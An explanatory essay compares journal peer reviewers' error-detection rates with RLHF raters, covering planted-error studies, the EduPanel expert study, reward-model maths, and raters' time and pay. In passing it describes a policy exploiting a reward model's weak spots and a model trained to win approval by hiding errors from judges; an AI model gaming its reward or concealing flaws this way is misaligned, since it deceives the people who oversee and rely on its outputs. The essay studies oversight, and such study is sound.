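# Journal Reviewers and AI Training Raters: What Expert Error-Detection Rates Say About Training on Human Feedback

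## How a journal reviews a paper and how raters train a model

In peer review, an academic journal asks outside researchers, called reviewers, to judge a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. Reviewers are usually unpaid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI model's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Raters are people paid to compare, score or correct AI outputs, and they may be lay people or experts.

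People compare peer review with RLHF because RLHF assumes that raters can tell good work from bad. If they can't, training still moves the model towards whatever they happened to like. Peer reviewers are experts who try to make the same distinction, and researchers have spent decades checking how well they do it. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis that pooled 45 studies, with results from the 1970s to the 2000s. Other researchers planted errors in manuscripts and found that reviewers noticed roughly a quarter to a third of the serious ones. Raters often know less than reviewers, but whether that makes them a poor basis for training depends a good deal on how the two procedures work.

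### A manuscript at a journal

When researchers submit a manuscript to a journal, an editor reads it first. Editors reject many submissions at this stage because the topic does not fit or the work looks weak. If the manuscript deserves a closer look, the editor invites researchers who work on related questions until two or three agree to review it. Reviewers can be hard to find. Aczel and colleagues note that qualified reviewers often lack the time and incentive for a careful review, and that few people can assess every part of a specialised paper. Editors occasionally ask a statistician to review only the statistics.

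Each reviewer reads the manuscript separately and writes a report, usually a list of comments for the authors plus a recommendation to the editor to accept the paper, ask for minor or major changes, or reject it. The editor weighs the reports, which may contradict each other, and decides. If the editor asks for a revision, the authors change the text and answer the comments point by point, and the editor then either decides or sends the new version out again. In the social sciences, editors often add new reviewers at this point. Aczel and colleagues think this may cause more trouble than it solves, because the new reviewers raise fresh objections and dislike changes that the earlier reviewers asked for. An evaluation typically takes several months, and a paper that goes through a full cycle of rejection and revision can take years to appear.

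Reviewers see the manuscript, its figures and tables, and any supplementary files. They seldom see the raw data or the code, and they were not in the laboratory. A reviewer can therefore catch a conclusion that the results don't support, but is unlikely to notice a mistyped spreadsheet column unless it produces an odd number in the paper. Some journals and leading AI conferences now ask authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, which seems to increase the sharing of code and data. Lack of access does not explain every missed error, though. Aczel and colleagues cite a finding that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were misreported, and a reader can often catch such errors by recomputing a p-value from the numbers reported with it.

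### A prompt in RLHF

The standard method for training a model on human feedback comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes it in full. The basic method is still used, though the details have changed. OpenAI began with a model that could continue a text and trained it to imitate answers that hired people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model followed instructions passably and became the starting point for the later stages of training.

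Next, the model receives a prompt, such as a user's question, and produces several answers, and a rater says which is better. In an earlier experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four answers, which made better use of the effort of reading each prompt. The InstructGPT raters, about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody at this stage has to write the ideal answer. People often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write a good one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

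Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, and the next step uses only that preference.

Raters see the prompt and the answers but not the person who wrote the prompt. The InstructGPT raters had to infer from the text alone what the user wanted, and they were told to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a rater's reading might differ from what the user had meant.

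Raters cannot judge every answer that the policy (the model in training) will produce, so developers fit a reward model to the judgements they have. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

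This is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log *P* over those choices. A pair adds 0.13 to that sum if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores that answer 2 points lower, so fitting adjusts the model much more in response to the second kind of pair.

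Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. No point on the scale therefore naturally stands for "correct". Similarly, Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the answer labeled as chosen is only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

The last step needs no raters at all. OpenAI ran the InstructGPT policy on a further 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher scores. In the notation of Liu and colleagues the algorithm looks for the policy π that achieves

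$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer. The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, and τ sets how much that drift costs. At the optimum, an answer can improve its odds against another answer tenfold, relative to the starting model, only if its reward is higher by τ times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3τ. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to drift may exploit its weak spots.

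Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, which leaves the raters' job unchanged. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimization.

An editor reads a reviewer's report, which is about one manuscript. A rater's choice is instead one data point used to fit a model, which then scores answers that no person reads.

### Where the feedback comes from now

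Developers no longer rely only on human raters for feedback. They also use AI graders, which are models that score another model's outputs, and rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria that an expert or a model writes for a particular prompt. An AI grader usually applies the rubric. Developers also use automatic tests, which check a mathematical answer against a key or run a program to see whether it works.

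The share each of these supplied in 2025 and 2026 is not public. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" alongside code, prose and synthetic text, but gives only one size range for all the text combined, more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

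Training plainly relies more on automatic tests than it did. The method got its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, only in late 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then spent 147,000 hours of GPU time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, around 5% of the total computing, and by 2026 a single experimental run could take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Those figures measure computing rather than judgements, so they don't show what share of the judgements comes from each source. Human preferences are also expensive. Lambert estimates that one costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI grader costs under a cent. Developers still use them, however. DeepSeek's final stage combined automatic tests with reward models for general preferences, Nvidia mixes human preference data from the contractor Scale AI with feedback from models,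 and Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard their human data as a major advantage.

The other sources also depend on human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a test measures the right thing, and a test that checks only the final answer will pass a solution reached by bad reasoning. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One item requires exactly five artifacts, which any grader can count. Another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which is as much a matter of taste as anything a rater decides. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model chooses between two answers according to a principle written by people. A test will always miss a kind of flaw that its writer never thought of. Rubrics and principles have a similar weakness, though a capable grader may sometimes notice more than its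 instructions mention. How well people recognise bad work therefore matters even when no rater is involved.

### Verdicts, flaws and kinds of error

A journal reviewer gives a verdict and the reasons for it, while a rater usually gives only a verdict. The InstructGPT raters also scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as invented facts, but the reward model was trained only on how they ranked the answers. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but the researchers used only which answer each rater preferred.

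A reviewer or rater can reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. A reviewer may reject a paper because it is dull, without noticing that its statistics are wrong. A rater who knows nothing about South African politics may prefer the Ramaphosa answer because it is longer and more polite. A rater may also spot a serious mistake in an answer and still prefer it because the alternative is worse. Experiments with planted errors mostly count the flaws that reviewers name, while reward models learn from verdicts, so a low score in these experiments does not directly imply a low rate of correct preferences. But a correct preference comes without an explanation, so from the South African pair alone, a reward model could just as well learn that long and cautious answers win.

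The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that a judge notices a given flaw. If 100 reviewers read a report of a drug trial that did not assign patients to the two groups at random, and 30 of them object to this, *d* for that flaw is 0.30. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that a judge faults sound work. If 100 reviewers read a version with proper random assignment and 10 still complain about the assignment, *f* is 0.10. Both rates are needed to tell how well a judge separates flawed work from sound work, because a reviewer who objects to everything has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1.

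Random error is misjudgement that varies from judge to judge. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and raters make mistakes independently, one from tiredness and another from misreading a line. A majority of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Systematic error is misjudgement that most judges share. Suppose two answers give different maximum doses for a medicine, and 70% of raters prefer the wrong one because it sounds more confident and they have nothing to check it against. A majority of 25 then picks the wrong dose about 98% of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse.

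Random error is usually estimated from how often judges agree, because measuring agreement requires no answer key. In the meta-analysis of 45 studies, two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. If all their disagreement were random and every pair of answers equally hard to judge, each rater would be picking the better answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. But this calculation assumes there is no systematic error, and raters who all fall for the same confidently stated mistake still agree with each other.

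Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of random error (noise) but little systematic error (bias), and that data from AI graders is the reverse. But Lambert also lists several biases in human preference data. An answer's opening words, length, formatting and agreement with the user's opinions can all sway a rater's choice. Adding more raters with the same tastes would not remove these systematic errors.

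To measure systematic error, a researcher has to know independently which errors there were to find. Aczel and colleagues point out that peer review has no accepted standard for measuring the quality of a review. Researchers can get around this by planting errors in a paper, at least for the errors they think to plant.

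## What experiments with planted errors found

### Experiments at medical journals

In the 1990s the BMJ, a general medical journal based in London, tested its own reviewers this way. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted but not yet printed, put eight weaknesses into its methods, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, 221 of whom returned reports. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, a detection rate of about 0.25. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in the editorial *Peer review: reform or revolution?* that nobody had found more than five and that 16% had found none. He thought one could read the result as showing that peer review "does not work".

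Reviewers varied widely around the average. With the same one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, about 10% of them would have found none by chance alone. The actual share was higher, so some reviewers were probably less careful or less skilled than others.

Godlee and colleagues designed their study to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses reviewers found, and the group averages all lay between 1.7 and 2.1. But hiding the authors' names seemed to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the true effect may be small. If it is real, seeing the names changed reviewers' verdicts without changing how many flaws they found.

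Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran a similar experiment at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They sent 262 reviewers a manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended acceptance.

Lack of training might explain these results. *Peer review: some questions from Socrates* (Martyn, 2011) is an imaginary conversation about the BMJ experiment, which Martyn had helped to run. When the editor in it admits that hardly anyone is trained to review papers, Socrates asks whether he really went to the trouble of showing that untrained people do a difficult job badly.

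The BMJ then tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers (a later report of the trial gives 607). They took three published papers on randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, a second received a self-study package on the same material, and a third got no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

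*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (a detection rate of 0.29), 2.71 in the second (0.30) and 3.0 in the third (0.33). Some of the rise probably came from weaker reviewers dropping out of the trial. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued.

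Reviewers again differed a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally good and all errors equally easy to see.

The effect of training shows in the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found:

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
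|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each reviewer's starting score and the number of comparisons. The self-study package raised editors' ratings of the reviews by 0.29 on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 the researchers had set before the trial as the smallest gain that would matter to an editor. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected the training to improve their reviews.

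The trained reviewers did not find more errors by working longer. Schroter and colleagues found that training made no significant difference to the time reviewers reported spending, and all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis by Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), compared training with the usual process across several trials and found no improvement in the quality of reports. Those trials tested workshops, feedback and similar short measures. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier observational research in which long training in epidemiology and statistics was associated with better reviewing, so a day's course may be too short.

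Reviewers found some errors much more easily than others. The error they named most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, meaning that the method of assigning patients to treatments favoured one group. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were worse at finding errors about the context of a study.

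### Experts checking an AI grader

Reviewers in these experiments had to search a whole manuscript for problems without being told where to look. People who check AI outputs often have a narrower task, because they see one output at a time and only judge whether it is right. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well experts do this in *EduPanel*. They built an AI grader, also called EduPanel, that watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing, with a written reason for each score.

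Dong and colleagues paid 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 videos on ten criteria. The experts first scored the videos without seeing the grader's opinion. In a second round they saw its score and reason for each criterion, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the grader's scores by at least two points, for instance from 4 to 2. They told the experts that the grader could be wrong and asked them to check it, but did not tell them about the altered scores.

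The analysis used 26 altered scores, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh, and 80 unaltered scores that lay within a point of a reference score. An expert who rated their agreement with a score 1 or 2 was counted as objecting to it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (*d* = 0.44) and wrongly objected to 10% of the unaltered scores (*f* = 0.10). They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

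These rates depend on the cut-off for counting a rating as an objection. If the researchers had also counted a neutral 3, both rates would have been at least as high. Dong and colleagues therefore also report a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. Given a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen sound score, the expert agrees less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts who catch fewer than half of the errors can therefore still be fairly good at telling which scores to distrust.

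Because the study measured false alarms, we can calculate how often an expert's objection was correct. Twelve experts each checked 26 planted errors, and about 137 of their 312 judgements were correct objections. The same experts made 960 judgements on sound scores and objected about 96 times, so roughly two in five of their objections were to a score that was right. That share would be higher if errors were rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong, experts with the same two rates would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so fewer than one objection in five would be correct. Some of the study's false alarms may have been fair complaints, though, since a "sound" score could still be a point off.

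The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But these experts had already scored the video themselves, so one who thought the grader was wrong had good reason to keep their own score. The low revision rate after sound scores is harder to justify, because the experts' own scores were on average further from the reference than the grader's.

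The experts had an easier job than a journal reviewer. They knew which judgement to check, they had already formed their own view of it, and the planted errors were large. The researchers also dropped any planted error that an expert could not verify from the video itself. Experts did much worse on one mistake that nobody had planted. The narrator of a video on meiosis placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, but it happens before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. The 44% rate is therefore a poor guide to errors that take outside knowledge to see.

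The study is also small, with 12 experts and 26 planted errors, and a single researcher set the reference scores after seeing the grader's comments. That scoring method probably matters little for detection, because the 77% figure barely changed when Dong and colleagues built the reference from the experts' own first-round ratings instead.

### What a detection rate measures

A planted-error experiment measures how often judges name errors chosen by the investigators, in documents and under conditions the investigators also chose. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued in Times Higher Education that artificial studies of peer review remove its social context and build in their designers' assumptions, which biases them towards what the designers already believed. Her point about assumptions is fair when applied to the choice of errors. If Schroter and colleagues had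 planted only errors as visible as biased randomisation, the detection rate would have been about twice as high, and subtler errors would have lowered it. But the three journal experiments used different papers and different errors, and reviewers in all three caught a quarter to a third of them, which would be odd if the result depended mostly on the designers' choices.

Nobody in these experiments tried to hide the errors. Schroter and colleagues describe their three papers as straightforward accounts of randomised trials and thought all three should be rejected. An author who makes an honest mistake doesn't hide it either, but usually believes the result and writes the rest of the paper to fit it. A planted error may clash with the text around it, which could make it easier to notice. An author who invents data, or a model trained to win approval, is a harder case, and these experiments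 provide no direct evidence about either.

Other features of the BMJ trial may have lowered the detection rate. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and the journal didn't pay them, so they may have made less effort than usual, although knowing that someone would score their work may have made them try harder. The 1998 experiment is a partial check on this, because Godlee and colleagues sent the paper to one group as if it were an ordinary submission. That group did not differ significantly from the groups that knew about the study. The papers in the later trial were also outside most reviewers' specialities, although the researchers had chosen topics relevant to every branch of medicine. Some reviewers found the original articles in a literature search. A few of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had altered it and looked harder.

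Nine major errors is also a lot for one paper, and Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it. A reviewer who stops after finding three fatal errors has done the job but scores only three out of nine. This can't be the main explanation, however, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they missed most of the errors and found fewer than the reviewers who did recommend it.

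A paper's reported result can change how many errors reviewers detect, even when the errors are the same. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that one described a positive finding and the other found no difference between treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, the reviewers detected more errors in the version with no difference. They also gave the positive version higher scores for its identical methods. Reviewers apparently check a paper less carefully when its result is welcome, and because this sways many reviewers in the same direction, the error is systematic.

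The published rates also are for a single reviewer, while a journal normally uses two or three. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it about 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to notice tends to be hard for the others.

A more serious gap is that the journal experiments seldom report a false-alarm rate. Godlee and colleagues, and later Schroter and colleagues, sent every reviewer a flawed paper, so they could not measure how often reviewers would have made the same complaint about a sound one. Sending half of the reviewers a clean version would have shown this. EduPanel is the exception, because its experts saw both sound and altered scores.

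The reviewers' verdicts are also hard to interpret because the BMJ trial included no sound papers for comparison. Untrained reviewers named an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it, as did 92% of those given the self-study package. Perhaps reviewers can tell that a paper is bad without being able to list its errors. They may also just reject most papers, since the BMJ receives thousands of manuscripts a year and has room for only a small proportion. Training may then have made them harsher without making them much better at telling good papers from bad.

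A correct verdict matters less if the reason for it is wrong. Many reviewers who rejected the BMJ papers did not name the biased randomisation, and some who did name it did not recommend rejection. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that most research on how people and models check AI outputs has measured whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, and far less has examined whether they find the real problem when they reject one. A judge who relies on a rule of thumb may do well on easy questions and fail on harder ones.

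A judge who rejects a mathematical proof because it is short and careless, without noticing that it divides by zero, will probably accept a longer, tidier proof with the same mistake.

Recchia and colleagues assembled a collection that lets researchers test for this. It has five sets of questions with long worked solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. Because the collection includes both correct and flawed solutions, researchers can measure false alarms as well as detections, and can check whether a judge who rejects a solution names the flaw that the expert marked. The collection focuses on errors that make the final answer wrong, whereas a trial with a planted flaw in its method might still have reached a true conclusion. For some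 of the sets, Recchia and colleagues prompted models to insert flaws, then people reviewed the results and experts sometimes improved or rewrote them. They did not train any model to produce flaws that a judge would miss.

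## Time, pay and volume

The reviewers who missed most of the planted errors were unpaid and fitted reviewing around their jobs. Raters earn a wage, work to limits a contractor sets, and may judge hundreds of answers on one project. If working conditions explain much of what reviewers miss, reviewers' detection rates are a poor guide to what raters would catch.

### Hours for a manuscript, minutes for an answer

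Reviewers typically report spending between four and nine hours on a review. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, surveyed 308 reviewers from 33 countries and found a median of four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, list earlier surveys that gave 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. Austrian social scientists reported an average of 7.35 hours in a survey described in *The political economy of academic publishing*. Individuals vary widely. In SciPinion's *The current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of scientists said they usually spend two to four hours, and 7% said they spend more than 16 on some reviews. These figures are reviewers' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how much they work.

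Figures for raters are much scarcer. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models through a contractor, GlobalLogic. She had 30 minutes for each task when she started and 15 minutes six months later, according to a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. This is one worker's account, and other projects may allow more or less time. In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues gave raters three to ten minutes.

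Reviewers and raters have more similar amounts of time per word than their total times suggest. A reviewer who spends four hours on a 6,000-word manuscript has four minutes per 100 words, including the time to write the report. A rater with 15 minutes has three minutes per 100 words when judging one 500-word answer, or one and a half when comparing two. The rater is at a much greater disadvantage when a check takes the same time regardless of the text's length. If looking up a cited source takes five minutes, checking an answer with four citations takes 20 minutes, which is more than the whole task allows, while a reviewer with four hours can spend one of them on the references. Time limits therefore probably do the most harm when a judge can find an error only by looking something up.

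Some rating work takes much longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer called Katya who found work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, about as long as a journal review, and other workers checked the result. Her next project was ordinary rating, scoring chatbot conversations on whether the model followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Developers don't publish how much of their data comes from each kind of work, so outsiders can't calculate the average time spent on a judgement.

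### What the work pays

LeBlanc and colleagues found that 87.5% of the reviewers they surveyed had never received any compensation. The others mostly got a discount on publishing fees or temporary access to a journal's library. The time a reviewer spends on a first review is worth about $179 in salary, which in practice an employer pays.

Journals are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises data from ScholarOne, a journal submission system. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018, but the rate has since fallen to 22%. According to Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne, editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018.

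Some journals have therefore tried paying reviewers. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which sent 715 review invitations between September 2023 and March 2024. The invitations alternated every two weeks between offering $250 for a completed review and offering no payment.

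*Biology Open* changed other terms of reviewing along with the fee. Gorelick and Clark (2025), in *Fast & Fair peer review*, describe a pilot in which the journal signed contracts with reviewers before it had manuscripts for them. Some received £220 per manuscript and others a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three manuscripts. The Company of Biologists, the journal's publisher, asks these reviewers to have a PhD and ideally five or more years of research experience since. They must answer an invitation within one working day and deliver the report within four. The pilot covered 20 manuscripts in late 2024, and *Biology Open 2024*, the editor's annual report, gives an average of 4.6 working days to a first decision. In 2025 the journal made the £220 fee its normal arrangement. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, writes that reviewers who don't submit a good report on time don't get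 paid. The 2025 results below come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

| Paid v unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 53% v 48% | 67% v 23% |
| Accepted reviews completed | 94% v 88% | 98% v 87% |
| Speed | 11 v 12 days to a report | 5.5 v 37.7 working days to a first decision |
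| Editors' ratings of the reports | median 75 v 75 out of 100 | fewer low scores when paid |

At *Critical Care Medicine*, the five-point difference in accepted invitations could easily be chance. The share of invitations that ended in a finished review rose from 42% to 50%, which is probably a real but modest effect. *Biology Open* found far larger differences, but its comparison was weaker. Its paid reviewers had signed up because they were willing to work quickly for money, and a manuscript went to them only if the pool included someone with the right expertise. Much of the time saved must also have come from no longer having to search for reviewers.

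Paying every reviewer would be expensive. In their conference abstract *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton and colleagues estimate that the $250 fee in their trial would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the cost of the *Biology Open* pilot at £50,000 to £60,000, of which only £16,820 went to reviewers. Much of the rest paid for staff, contracts and software, so a larger scheme should cost less per paper.

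Raters' pay varies widely. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive material, a different task from comparing answers (The Nation, 2025). Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that contractors who checked answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, earned as little as $14 an hour. GlobalLogic later employed "super raters", including writers and teachers, for Google's AI products. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that they initially earned $28 to $32 an hour and that workers hired later, through other contractors, got $18 to $22.

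Specialists earn much more than AI trainers generally. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI, Mercor gives its average rate as $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found adverts for attorneys at $400. These are mostly advertised rates, which workers may not get. Dagens PS also cites a firm that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. A payment of $250 for a four-hour review comes to about $62 an hour, so a doctor would usually earn more by rating for Mercor than by reviewing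 for *Critical Care Medicine*.

Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day. If all of that went on work at its average rate, it would buy about 36,000 hours a day. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe estimated that reviewers worldwide spent about 130 million hours on journal reviews in 2020, or roughly 360,000 a day, mostly unpaid. On these rough figures, Mercor buys about a tenth as many hours of professional judgement as all the world's journals receive. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply.

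### How many judgements, and how far each one goes

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe assume that an accepted manuscript gets three reviews, two in the first round and one in the second, and that a manuscript rejected after review gets two. That gives 21.8 million reviews for 2020. By their count, the average reviewer writes 4.73 reviews a year. LeBlanc and colleagues found a median of six first reviews and three second reviews.

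Few developers have published enough detail to do the same calculation for raters, but OpenAI did for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, an average of roughly 825 prompts each. A journal reviewer doing six first reviews a year would need more than a century to make as many judgements.

The raters read between 132,000 and 297,000 answers, at four to nine per prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The higher figure overstates the raters' contribution, because comparisons from one ranking are not independent. A rater who mistakenly puts the worst of nine answers first gets eight of the 36 pairs wrong. OpenAI's researchers found that the reward model overfitted (learned quirks of its training examples) when they treated the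 pairs as separate data points, so they processed each ranking as a single unit.

The reward model, trained on these rankings, then scored answers that nobody had read. In one training run the policy wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each of the 31,000 unlabelled prompts, and the reward model scored all of them. OpenAI used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, so the model produced about 770,000 scores, or 23 for every human ranking. OpenAI could have repeated the training with different settings and got another 256,000 scores without paying raters again.

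When a journal reviewer misses an error, the oversight affects one paper. A rater's ranking affects the reward model's scores only through what the model learned from it. One rater's mistake has little effect among the other labels, but if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model applies it to every answer it scores.

Reuse also makes it affordable to give raters more time. If each InstructGPT ranking took half an hour, the whole set would have taken 16,500 hours, as much as about 4,000 journal reviews, and cost around $510,000 at the $31 an hour that Dagens PS gives as typical. Giving raters two hours for each ranking would have cost another $1.5 million. Journals can't spread the cost of a review this way, because every new manuscript needs its own. AI developers therefore have more freedom to lengthen rating tasks than journals have to lengthen reviews, since an unpaid reviewer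 can spare only four hours.

### Checks on the judges

An editor chooses reviewers for their expertise and reputation, and can ignore a bad report or stop inviting its writer. Travis M. and Greenberg (2025), in *The strengths and weaknesses of one of science's most important safeguards*, argue that careless reviewers otherwise face few consequences, since an author who receives a poor review can only appeal to the editor. *Biology Open* is unusual in withholding the fee for a bad report. Even there the editor judges only what the report contains, so an editor who hasn't noticed an error in the manuscript can't tell that the reviewer missed it.

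Contractors and developers check raters much more closely than journals check reviewers. OpenAI tested candidate raters for InstructGPT by comparing their judgements with those of its own researchers, and generally looked for about 75% agreement. Mercor uses an AI interviewer to interview applicants by video, and requires those it hires to install time-tracking software. On Katya's first project, another group of workers checked what she and her colleagues wrote.

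Labelling companies also mix check items, whose answers they already know, into the ordinary work. This is in effect a planted-error experiment that lasts as long as the rater keeps the job, whereas journals have planted errors only for occasional studies. Judging one rater takes many check items. A rater who is right 70% of the time will get between five and nine out of ten correct more than 90% of the time, so ten items hardly distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one. After 100 items, the same rater's score will usually fall between 61 and 79, which is far more useful. Because the person who writes a check item has to know the answer, raters are never tested on the kinds of mistake that the company itself would miss.

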